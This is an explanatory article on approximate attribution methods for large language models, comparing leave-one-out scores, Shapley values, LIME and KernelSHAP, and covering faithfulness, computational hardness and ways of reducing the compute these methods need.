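# Approximate attribution for large AI models: cost and faithfulness

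## Attribution scores and the exact quantities behind them

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by assigning a number, the attribution score, to each part of the input or each component inside the model. The score indicates how much that part or component contributed to one particular output. For example, a hospital might want to know which words in a patient's notes led its model to flag the case as urgent. A developer might want to know which sentence of a long document led a chatbot to a wrong answer.

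Researchers have defined several exact scores of this kind, most of which require running the model many times on altered inputs. On a large model, this soon takes too much compute, so people use estimates that require less. These estimates can be inaccurate. The exact score can also misrepresent the model, in which case even a perfect estimate of it is misleading.

### Running a model with parts missing

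A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. One run from input to output is a forward pass. A backward pass goes from the output back through the neural network's layers and computes gradients, which measure how fast the output would change with a small change in each input or internal value.

Model-agnostic methods use only forward passes, feeding inputs to the model and reading its outputs, so they work on a commercial model behind an interface as well as on one whose weights are public. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted this type of explainer partly because it would also work on future classifiers. Model-specific methods use the model's internals: gradients, the attention weights with which a language model mixes information between tokens, or the mathematical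 form of its layers.

Most exact scores rely on masking, which means removing parts of the input and running the model on the rest. Few models accept an input with missing parts, so masking needs a convention for handling them. With text, one can delete the words, replace them with a placeholder, or block the model's attention to them. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses attention blocking with models that read images and text together. With a table of numbers, one can substitute a fixed baseline value or average the output over values drawn from real data.

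Once the convention is settled, each subset $S$ of the full set of parts $N$ has a value. The value function $v(S)$ is the number the model returns when only the parts in $S$ remain, for example the log-probability of its original answer. Other choices are common. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini lists of symptoms, asked for a diagnosis, and scored each shortened list by how similar the new answer was to the original one. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same list can produce two different values. To avoid this, the study stored the first answer for each list and reused it.

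These conventions can change the scores substantially. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero replacing any missing value. Being male gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model if they code men as 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

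### Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values

With $d$ parts there are $2^d$ subsets, each with a value, which is far too many values to show anyone. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 published methods by three choices: how to remove parts, which behaviour of the model to watch, and how to summarise the results as scores. The first two choices determine the value function. A reference score is the exact quantity that a method using less compute tries to estimate, and the two most common reference scores differ in the third choice.

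The leave-one-out effect of part $i$ is the change in output when that part goes and everything else stays:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Start with nothing, add the parts one at a time in some order, and note how much the output moves when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders. Grouping the orders by which parts were already there gives the usual formula:

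$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$.

An input of three words, "not", "good" and "film", is small enough to work through by hand. A sentiment model outputs +1 if "good" is kept without "not", −1 if both are kept, and 0 otherwise, so the full input gets −1.

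We compute the leave-one-out effects by removing one word at a time. Without "not", the output is +1, so the effect of "not" is −1 − 1 = −2. Without "good", the output is 0, so the effect of "good" is −1 − 0 = −1. Removing "film" changes nothing, so its effect is 0.

A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over the six orders in which the three words can be added. "Film" never changes the output, so its score is 0 and only the order of the other two words matters. In the three orders where "good" comes before "not", "good" raises the output from 0 to +1 and "not" then lowers it by 2. In the other three, "not" has no effect and "good" then lowers the output from 0 to −1. The average is (−2 + 0)/2 = −1 for "not" and (+1 − 1)/2 = 0 for "good".

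The two references, leave-one-out and the Shapley value, score "good" differently even before any approximation. Leave-one-out gives it half the weight of "not", while the Shapley value gives it the same score as the irrelevant word "film".

The Shapley scores add up to −1, the difference between the output on the full input and the output on nothing. This property is called efficiency. As Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues recount in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency and three other properties: equal scores for interchangeable parts, zero for a part that never matters, and scores that add when value functions add. The leave-one-out scores add up to −3, three times the actual change. Naudot and colleagues prove that leave-one-out scores need not add up to the actual change, using two parts that yield 1 together and 0 otherwise.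 Each part has a leave-one-out effect of 1, for a total of 2. When parts are redundant, the leave-one-out total can instead be too small. If either of two words is enough to produce the output, removing one of them changes nothing, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero, while the Shapley value gives each word half the credit. In the symptom experiment, the similarity between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values fluctuated noticeably with the number of symptoms listed.

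### LIME and KernelSHAP

The same masked copies can also serve as data for a regression. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains one prediction by fitting a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the model's outputs on altered copies of that one input. The procedure draws random masked copies, runs the model on each, gives every copy a weight $\pi(S)$ that grows with its closeness to the original, and then fits a weighted sum

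$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

by choosing the coefficients that minimise the total of $\pi(S)\,[v(S) - g(S)]^2$. The coefficient of each word is its attribution score. LIME also caps the number of words with a nonzero coefficient, to keep the result readable.

The coefficients of LIME's surrogate depend heavily on the weights. For "not good film", if the weights count only the full input and the three copies that lack one word, the surrogate can match all four outputs exactly, and its coefficients are the leave-one-out effects, −2, −1 and 0. If all eight copies count equally, the coefficients are the Shapley values, −1, 0 and 0. Equal weights give Shapley values here because no interaction involves more than two words, but they do not do so in general. Changing how LIME measures closeness may therefore change the quantity it estimates as well as the accuracy of the estimate.

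Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME's weights are heuristic and do not in general recover Shapley values, and worked out weights that do:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty copy and the full copy, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. Very small and very large subsets get more weight than medium-sized ones. The resulting method is KernelSHAP, and SHAP has become the common name for Shapley-value explanations of models in general.

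In the three-word case the formula gives each of the six partial copies a weight of 1/3. Call the scores of "not", "good" and "film" $a$, $b$ and $c$. The match at both ends requires $a + b + c = -1$, and with that condition the sum of squared errors reduces to

$$a^2 + (a+2)^2 + 2b^2 + 2c^2 + 2$$

which is smallest at $a = -1$, $b = 0$, $c = 0$. The regression has found the Shapley values without going through a single order.

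The guarantee holds when the regression includes every subset. Each subset requires a model run, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of them and its output is an estimate. Fumagalli and colleagues describe the estimator as consistent, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows towards all $2^d$ subsets.

### Distance from the reference

Approximation error is the gap between a low-compute estimate and the reference score it approximates, so it is defined only once the reference is specified. For example, scores of −0.9, 0.1 and 0 for the three words would approximate the Shapley values well but the leave-one-out effects poorly.

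Studies report the gap between approximate scores and exact values in several ways, which do not always agree. As an illustration, the leave-one-out scores (−2, −1, 0) can serve as an approximation of the Shapley values (−1, 0, 0) that takes less compute.

- Correlation measures how closely two lists of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1; Pearson's version compares the numbers, Spearman's compares only the rankings, and both come to 0.87 here.
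- Recall of the top items is the share of the reference's $k$ highest-ranked parts that also appear among the top $k$ of the cheap ranking; for $k = 1$, ranking by size, it is perfect here, since both lists put "not" first.
- Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between a cheap score and its reference, ignoring sign: here (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67.
- R² on masked inputs is the share of the variation in the model's outputs across masked copies that a surrogate predicts, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than the average output.

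Unlike the other measures, R² compares the scores directly with the model's behaviour, not with reference scores. It also shows how much an additive explanation leaves out. Across all eight copies of "not good film", the best possible weighted sum has an R² of 0.5, because no sum of separate word effects can express how "not" reverses "good". Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, ran a similar exercise on real models. They put the question "3+2=" after every combination of one optional instruction and ten optional worked examples, some of them wrong, for a total of 8,192 prompts. A regression on the separate components explained 72% of the variation in how strongly Mistral-7B favoured the right answer, and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B.

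On large models, the reference scores used to judge an approximation are often estimates too. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compare their fast method with KernelSHAP using 1,500 sampled subsets, which they chose because its results had stabilised. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of text-reading decision models, compares Shapley estimates from 512 and 1,024 subsets and finds a Spearman correlation of 0.86 for one of its two variants. Such agreement is evidence that the sampling has stabilised, but it cannot reveal any error that both estimates share.

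### Whether the reference is faithful

Even with no approximation error, an attribution score describes only the experiment that defines it and can mislead readers about others. For example, "good" has a Shapley value of 0 even though the model uses the word. Deleting "good" changes the output from −1 to 0, while "good" on its own raises it from 0 to +1, and these two effects cancel in the average. The leave-one-out scores correctly measure the effect of the deletion but don't show what "good" does in the absence of "not".

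An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what drives the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge might take an explanation of a prediction about reoffending at face value.

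Human approval is therefore not a test of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Some of the early evidence for Shapley values comes from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018), in which 34 people saw a small model of disease risk and were asked to divide a 60-point rise between fever and cough. The most common answer was the equal split that the Shapley value gives. This result reflects human intuitions of fairness, so it is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

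Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that treating highlighted words as a faithful explanation assumes that each part of the input contributes independently. The phrase "not good film" violates this assumption because "not" changes what "good" contributes. They argue that any explanation shorter than the model loses something, so a counterexample will always turn up, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is on a given model, task or kind of input.

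A claim that attribution scores are faithful means little without the name of the test used. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have seen inputs altered in this way during training. The second condition is included because a model's response to unfamiliar inputs may not reflect how it handles ordinary ones. Masking often fails this condition. In the audit of decision models, replacing words with a mask placeholder lowered scores on comprehensiveness, a standard test that removes the top-ranked words together and measures how far the output falls. The audit's explanation is that the placeholders were unfamiliar to the models.

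In the same audit, both Shapley variants clearly beat leave-one-out on all three faithfulness measures. Some advantage is to be expected, at least on comprehensiveness, because that test removes several words at once, while leave-one-out measures only the effect of removing a single word.

Shapley scores do less well on features inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies them to features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that separates a model's internal signals, and compares the scores with the measured effects of intervening on those features. Most of the associations were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The scores could identify a sentiment signal that the experimenters had inserted (0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They failed to locate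 one that the experimenters had deleted (0.52 and 0.51), although a separate readout detected the deletion correctly in 77% of cases. Shapley scores divide credit among the features that are present, so they are a weak guide to what is absent. Unless the SHAP scores are exact, part of the mismatch with the measured effects could be approximation error.

Disagreement between two methods is ambiguous in the same way. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which six attribution methods, explaining the same predictions on four tasks, had a median Spearman correlation below 0.5. Some of those methods may have been poor estimators, but others were estimating different quantities, and more computation would not make them agree.

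### Exact scores from the structure of a model

For decision trees, a model-specific method can take less computation than a model-agnostic one without being less accurate. A tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether blood pressure exceeds some threshold, until the input reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. Practical models add up the predictions of hundreds or thousands of trees. Computing Shapley values for such a model directly from the definition requires going through every subset of its features.

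TreeSHAP, the algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues, computes the same values in one pass down each tree. At every branch it tracks the proportion of all possible subsets that would go down each side, with a separate count for each subset size because the Shapley weight depends on size. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, over $M$ features, this reduces the running time from the order of $TL2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain, whereas the direct method would involve $2^{100}$ subsets.

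Exactness is still relative to a value function. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses the tree itself to define the output for a partial input. Where a split depends on a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages their outputs, weighted by how much training data went each way. TreeSHAP is exact for that definition. Chen and colleagues class this version as biased because they compare it with the true average output given the known features, which the tree's averages only roughly match. Interventional TreeSHAP instead fills in missing features from a set of real examples, and they class it as free of both bias and random variation. KernelSHAP estimates the same quantity without using the model's internal structure, and its answers vary slightly from sample to sample.

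Other model-specific methods trade accuracy for speed. The same classification lists DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which pass scores backwards through the layers of a neural network, as deterministic but biased. Whether the exact sum is tractable depends on the model's structure. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists the model classes with exact algorithms, including tree ensembles, linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. The list does not include the transformer networks behind large language models.

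## Why black-box explanation is expensive on a large model

A model-agnostic method learns about a model only by running it, so the compute it needs is a product of three quantities:

$$\text{total compute} = \text{runs per explanation} \times \text{compute per run} \times \text{outputs explained}$$

Each run of a large model takes more compute because every token passes through billions of parameters. The other two quantities also tend to grow because people use large models to read long documents and write long answers.

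### Runs per explanation

Leave-one-out scores for $d$ parts take $d+1$ runs: one on the full input and one with each part removed. Exact Shapley values take $2^d$ runs, because the Shapley formula gives every subset a nonzero weight, so any untested subset could change the scores. Five parts need 32 runs, 20 need about a million, and 100 need about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

Exact values are therefore practical to compute when the parts are few and large. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses a language model to score the risk disclosures in company filings, with each risk heading as one part. Companies in the S&P 500 report five headings on average, so an exact explanation takes 32 calls to the model. The drawback is that the sentences under each heading don't get their own scores.

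### Sampling error

With more parts, the usual solution is to sample. The simplest procedure averages each part's contribution over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. If a part's contribution varies between orders with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over $m$ random orders has a typical error of

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

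The word "not" in "not good film" contributes −2 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest, so the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its contribution is 1. A sample of 100 random orders gives a typical error of 0.1, and 400 orders give 0.05. Each order yields one contribution for every part but takes about $d$ runs for an input with $d$ parts, so 400 orders for an input with 100 parts take about 40,000 runs.

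This is far fewer than $2^{100}$ because the number of orders depends on how much the contributions vary, not on how many subsets exist. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), sampling reduces the computation from exponential to polynomial, but the model runs for a single explanation can still take a lot of compute on a large transformer.

KernelSHAP samples subsets instead of orders, and its error shrinks at the same rate once the sample is large. Many studies don't have the compute for a large sample. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) measured how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect the accuracy of five language models, using 200 sampled subsets per question, only twice the number of coefficients the regression has to fit. This was enough to identify the strongest adjectives, but the estimates for those in the middle of the ranking were noisier.

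Such noise can affect a study's conclusions. For the model phi-3, the rankings of adjectives on two sets of exam questions had a correlation of 0.002. Malmqvist concludes that the influential words depend on the task. That may be right, but sampling noise in both rankings would also push the correlation towards zero.

### Why exact Shapley values are hard to compute

A method that can read the model's weights might avoid testing every subset, as TreeSHAP does for decision trees. But several proofs show that no efficient general shortcut exists for neural networks, unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

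*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) studies value functions that fill in missing features with independently drawn random values. It proves that computing exact Shapley values is then as hard as computing the model's average output over all inputs. Half of the proof follows from efficiency, the property that the Shapley values add up to the model's output on this input minus its average output. Anyone who has the Shapley values can therefore find the average by subtraction. For the other half, the paper shows that computing the average several times, with different feature probabilities each time, gives linear equations that can be solved for the Shapley values.

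The average is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees but #P-hard for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability using an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to puzzles such as splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Computer scientists believe no algorithm can do this in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. The result extends to neural networks built from sigmoid neurons, because a single sigmoid neuron is a logistic regression.

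Shapley values remain hard to compute even when each missing feature is replaced with one fixed value, such as a mask placeholder, which removes the averaging. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* using a voting problem. Suppose a motion needs 6 votes and three members hold 4, 2 and 1 votes. The member with 1 vote can never change the result. In a large assembly, checking whether a given member is powerless is known to be hard. The proof constructs a sigmoid network that imitates the vote, in which a member's Shapley value exceeds a certain threshold exactly when that member has some power. A fast way to compute the Shapley values would therefore also solve the voting problem quickly.

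The difficulty of computing exact Shapley values depends more on a network's width than on its depth, at least for binarised networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or +1. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that a single hidden layer is enough to make the computation hard. If the width is fixed, the computation takes polynomial time however many layers there are. But the polynomial's degree grows with the width, so the result is unlikely to help with language models, whose layers are thousands of units wide.

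All these proofs concern the worst case within a class of models, and a particular trained network may be easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this with an algorithm that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a Shapley value. The algorithm divides the subsets into groups, for example those with and without a certain feature. For each group, it passes ranges of values through the network's layers to bound the contribution of the feature being explained. Dividing the groups further tightens the bounds until they meet at the exact value.

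On a linear model the bounds meet immediately, but in the worst case the number of groups still grows exponentially. In tests on tables and images, the algorithm handled orders of magnitude more subsets than earlier exact methods could. It is therefore useful for checking estimators on the kinds of networks tested, but it is still far from handling a language model with a document as input.

The proofs also allow approximation, within limits. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) studied classifiers that accept an input if it meets all the conditions on at least one of several lists. Under standard assumptions, it proved that no efficient randomised method can guarantee a small error relative to the size of the score. Even deciding which of two features has the higher score is hard.

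Ordinary sampling is consistent with this result because it controls the absolute error. If a model's output lies between 0 and 1, a moderate number of random orders can estimate any score to within 0.01, however many features there are. An estimate of a score of 0.000001 would need a far smaller error to be useful. Sampling can therefore find the parts with large scores, but it can't reliably rank parts whose scores are tiny or nearly equal.

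### Compute per run

Leave-one-out scores avoid the exponential number of runs but still take a lot of compute on a long input. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass through a model with $P$ parameters takes about $2PT$ arithmetic operations for an input of $T$ tokens, which is roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, apply this rule to a model that answers a question from a supplied text. They divide the text, or context $C$, into $|C|$ sources, such as sentences, each $T$ tokens long. The run on the full text comes free, because the model already did that work when it answered. Each of the other $|C|$ runs reads the $|C|-1$ sources that remain, so the total is

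$$2PT\,|C|\,(|C|-1)$$

For a model with 70 billion parameters and a text of 100 sentences, each 30 tokens long, this comes to

$$2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 30 \times 100 \times 99 \approx 4.2 \times 10^{16}$$

operations, or 99 times as many as reading the whole text once. The total grows with the square of the number of sources, because a longer text requires more runs and also makes each run longer. With 200 sentences it would be about four times as large.

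The formula leaves out the question and the answer, which are usually short compared with the text. The $2PT$ rule also omits the computation of attention between tokens, which becomes substantial when the input is very long.

Methods that sample subsets usually need even more compute. A LIME or KernelSHAP explanation of the same text with 1,000 subsets, each keeping half of the sentences on average, would take about $2.1 \times 10^{17}$ operations, five times as many as leave-one-out. Replacing the missing sentences with placeholders of the same length would double the number of operations.

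The amount of computation required affects which texts researchers can study. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used exact leave-one-out scores as a reference. To keep these practical to compute, they cut encyclopedia articles to their first ten paragraphs and left out scientific papers with 60 paragraphs or more. Their test texts from the remaining papers averaged about 4,100 tokens, which is short for a current language model.

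### What explanations have cost in practice

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, consider a user who wants to shorten a prompt for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o by removing the examples that contribute least. One LIME explanation takes about 1,000 queries, so a validation set of 50 inputs takes 50,000 and costs over $100. They point out that this can be far more than the shorter prompt would save.

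At GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, $100 for 50,000 queries implies prompts of roughly 800 tokens. Many prompts are now much longer. At the same price, 50,000 queries of 100,000 tokens each would cost $12,500, excluding output. Prices vary by model and over time, but at any given price the input cost is proportional to prompt length.

Tables of data are shorter than documents, but the calls still add up. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked language models to predict whether applicants would repay a loan, based on 21 features such as those found in a loan application. They sampled four random orders per applicant. For each masked input, they ran the model five times, filling in the missing features from five typical applicants. Their estimate is

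$$4 \text{ orders} \times 22 \text{ masked inputs} \times 5 \text{ fill-ins} = 440$$

calls per applicant, or 110,000 for the 250 applicants they explained with each model. By their calculation, KernelSHAP would have needed about 2,205 calls per applicant.

The figure of 440 comes from a formula, not a count of actual calls. According to the same paper, the software tests about 42 masked inputs per order, which would nearly double the total. Four orders are also a very small sample, so by the square-root rule the typical error is still half the standard deviation of a single contribution.

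The adjective study was larger, and Malmqvist put its total at about 1,425,000 calls. The main experiment, with 285 questions, 200 subsets per question and five models, took 285,000. Testing three ways of phrasing the prompt took another 427,500. The remaining 712,500, half the total, went to testing how adjectives change one another's effects, which a single list of scores can't show.

### Long answers, random outputs and closed models

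A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token is a separate prediction to explain. In Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an 8-token question with a 6-token answer requires 48 scores, one for each pair of question and answer tokens. The method explains the first answer token, adds it to the input, explains the second, and so on. Starting over for each token would take six times as many runs.

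Users who can see the model's probabilities can avoid most of this. One run on the masked question followed by the original answer returns the probability of every answer token, so the same runs can explain all six tokens. Users can also add up the log-probabilities to explain the answer as a whole, as *AttriBoT* does with its leave-one-out scores.

Companies that sell access to closed models often hide these probabilities. Mindful Modeler reports that GPT-5 and Claude returned none, while GPT-4 and Gemini returned them only for the most likely tokens. Without them, a user can see whether masking a word changed the answer but not whether it made the answer slightly less likely, so the scores are cruder. For longer answers, the user has to generate a new text from each masked prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. Generated tokens usually cost more than input tokens (four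 times as much for GPT-4o), which adds to the bill.

Closed models also don't expose their gradients, which rules out methods that replace many forward passes with a backward pass. This leaves users with model-agnostic methods on the models where each run tends to take the most compute.

Randomness in the output requires further calls. If a model answers a given prompt correctly half of the time, it takes 100 calls to estimate that success rate with a typical error of 0.05. Naudot and colleagues stored the first answer for each prompt and reused it, which makes the results repeatable, but the scores then depend on which answer came first.

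The extra calls don't all have to repeat the same prompt, because a regression also averages out noise across different subsets. But some prompts must repeat when there are more calls than subsets. To compare phrasings, Malmqvist sampled 100 subsets from a set of five adjectives, which has only 32 distinct subsets. If the model's answers were not random, 32 calls would have been enough to compute exact values.

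### Reusing computation for a shared beginning

Some of this compute is redundant, and removing it does not, in principle, change the scores. In each attention layer, a transformer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called its key and value, which the model uses to pass information from that token to later ones. In models that generate text from left to right, these lists depend only on the token and the ones before it. If two inputs begin with the same text, the keys and values for that part are identical, so they can be stored from the first run and reused in the second, which is called key-value caching.

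Leave-one-out scoring suits this technique well. When the method removes source $i$, the sources before it stay the same, and the model only has to process the $|C|-i$ sources after it. Removing the first of 100 sentences means processing the other 99 again, while removing the last means processing none. Adding up the work over all sources gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} 2PT\,(|C|-i) = PT\,|C|\,(|C|-1)$$

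which is half the original total. For the 70-billion-parameter example, it reduces $4.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations to $2.1 \times 10^{16}$.

In practice, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel measured a speedup of about 1.6 times instead of two. Part of the gap may arise because the model has to process the answer again in every run, which the formula ignores. Caching changed the scores very slightly, because rounding errors accumulated differently, but it still identified almost exactly the same important sources. The other techniques in *AttriBoT* save much more, but they introduce approximation error.

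Caching helps much less with LIME and KernelSHAP, which remove many parts at once. If a random subset keeps each sentence with a probability of one half, only one sentence on average comes before the first gap, and the model has to reprocess nearly everything after it. Caching helps more with methods that sample random orders, because each new input adds one sentence to the previous one. Everything before that sentence can come from the cache, which again saves about half of the work.

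## Reducing the number of model runs

Several methods cut the number of runs while treating the model as a black box. Each assumes something about how the model uses its input, for example that only a few sentences matter or that only neighbouring words affect one another. If the assumption is wrong for a particular input, the scores can be wrong.

### Scoring paragraphs before sentences

The simplest way to reduce the number of model runs is to divide the input into fewer, larger parts. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that write and summarise code. Its method, FeatureSHAP, scores whole requirements in a prompt instead of single tokens, which takes substantially less time and money. In one test, FeatureSHAP gave scores close to zero to added instructions that left the model's output unchanged.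 But a score for a whole requirement doesn't show which word in it mattered.

Coarse-to-fine methods recover some of this detail by splitting only the parts with the highest scores. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents one such framework, MExGen. It scores large units such as sentences and rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1. It then splits a unit into phrases or words if its score is above a threshold and among the highest few, and scores the new mix of split and unsplit units.

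Suppose a document has 100 sentences of 20 words each, and the method needs five runs per unit. Scoring all 2,000 words would take 10,000 runs, while scoring the sentences takes 500. Splitting the three highest-scoring sentences into words leaves 157 units (97 sentences and 60 words), which take another 785 runs, for a total of 1,285.

C-LIME, MExGen's version of LIME, uses about five or ten model runs per unit of text, while LIME by default uses thousands of runs, however short the text. C-LIME also removes only a few units at a time, so the altered copies stay close to the original. On a summarisation model with 306 million parameters, it found influential text more reliably than ordinary LIME did with the same units and at least as many runs.

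To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. MExGen beat PartitionSHAP, the standard method for text in the SHAP software library, on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was the 20-billion-parameter model Flan-UL2 on one set of news articles, where MExGen scored 32.1 and PartitionSHAP 33.2. On questions answered by Llama-3-8B, even MExGen's leave-one-out version scored 54.9, close to C-LIME's 56.4 and far above PartitionSHAP's 38.5. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the choice of units rather than from how MExGen estimates their scores.

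Liu and colleagues, in *AttriBoT*, use a similar search, called hierarchical attribution, to approximate leave-one-out scores. They remove each paragraph in turn, keep the fraction $\beta$ of paragraphs with the largest effects, and join these into a shorter text. They then compute leave-one-out scores for the sentences in the shorter text. In the notation of the earlier leave-one-out formula, with $H$ sentences per paragraph, the number of operations is

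$$2PT\,|C|\left[\left(\beta^2+\frac{1}{H}\right)|C|-\beta-1\right]$$

With 100 sentences in ten paragraphs, keeping two paragraphs reduces the number of runs from 100 to 30. The computation falls further, to about an eighth, because the last 20 runs are on a short text. If the number of paragraphs kept stays fixed, the saving approaches a factor of $H$ as the text grows.

This search assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences individually. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several encyclopedia articles. The two quantities had a Pearson correlation of 0.97. The paragraphs averaged only about four sentences, so the result is weaker evidence for long sections.

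Redundant sentences break the assumption that the effects of sentences add up to the effect of their paragraph. Suppose two sentences in a paragraph both give the year a bridge opened, and either one is enough for the model to answer. Removing either one alone has no effect, so their effects sum to 0, but removing the whole paragraph lowers the log-probability of the answer by, say, 4. The search therefore keeps the paragraph but gives both sentences a score of 0.

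If the two sentences are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score 0 and the search may discard them. If it keeps only one, the sentence in that paragraph scores 4 in the shortened text, although its exact leave-one-out effect is 0.

Pruning can also fail when a paragraph's effect is exactly the sum of its sentences' effects, as assumed. If one sentence raises the log-probability by 3 and another in the same paragraph lowers it by 3, the paragraph's effect is 0. The search may then discard the paragraph and lose two of the most influential sentences in the text.

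### Storing answers and sliding a window

Using larger units does not change the definition of the Shapley value. Naudot and colleagues study variants that change how the value function is measured or which subsets count. They focus on language models whose answers vary at random, and check which of three defining properties of the Shapley value each variant keeps. One of these is symmetry, which means that interchangeable parts get equal scores.

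| Method | Model runs for $n$ parts | Efficiency | Symmetry | Zero for irrelevant parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer each time | about $n2^n$ | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley, stored answers | $2^n$ | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window of $w$ parts | about $(n-w+1)2^w$ | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ | no | yes | yes |

Storing the model's answer for each subset and reusing it reduces the number of runs for ten parts from 10,240 to 1,024. It also restores efficiency, the property that the Shapley values sum to the difference between the answers for the full and empty inputs. This property holds because the terms for every other subset cancel in the sum. If the model generates a new random answer for each term, the terms differ slightly and no longer cancel. Averaging several answers per subset reduces the discrepancy but may not eliminate it.

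The other two properties hold only in a weak sense when the model's answers are random. Two parts get equal scores if their measured effects are equal in every subset, but random variation makes this unlikely even for interchangeable parts. Reusing a stored answer for each input avoids the problem, but only on the assumption that one answer represents the model's behaviour on that input. Naudot and colleagues warn that users may then think the model is less random than it is.

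Even with stored answers, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parts. The sliding window limits this growth by computing Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts at a time, with everything outside the window left in place. The window moves by one part at a time, and each part's score is its average over the windows that contain it. The method gives leave-one-out scores when the window holds one part and ordinary Shapley values when it covers the whole input.

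The earlier phrase "not good film" shows what happens in between. With a window of two words, "not" scores −1 in its only window. "Good" scores 0 in the window it shares with "not" and −1 in the window it shares with "film", where "not" is always present, so its average is −0.5. "Film" scores 0. The three scores add up to −1.5, but the actual change is −1.

Symmetry fails for a similar reason. Suppose the model instead returned 1 whenever "not" and "good" appeared together, and 0 otherwise. The two words would be interchangeable, but "not" would score 0.5 and "good" 0.75, because only "good" belongs to a second window.

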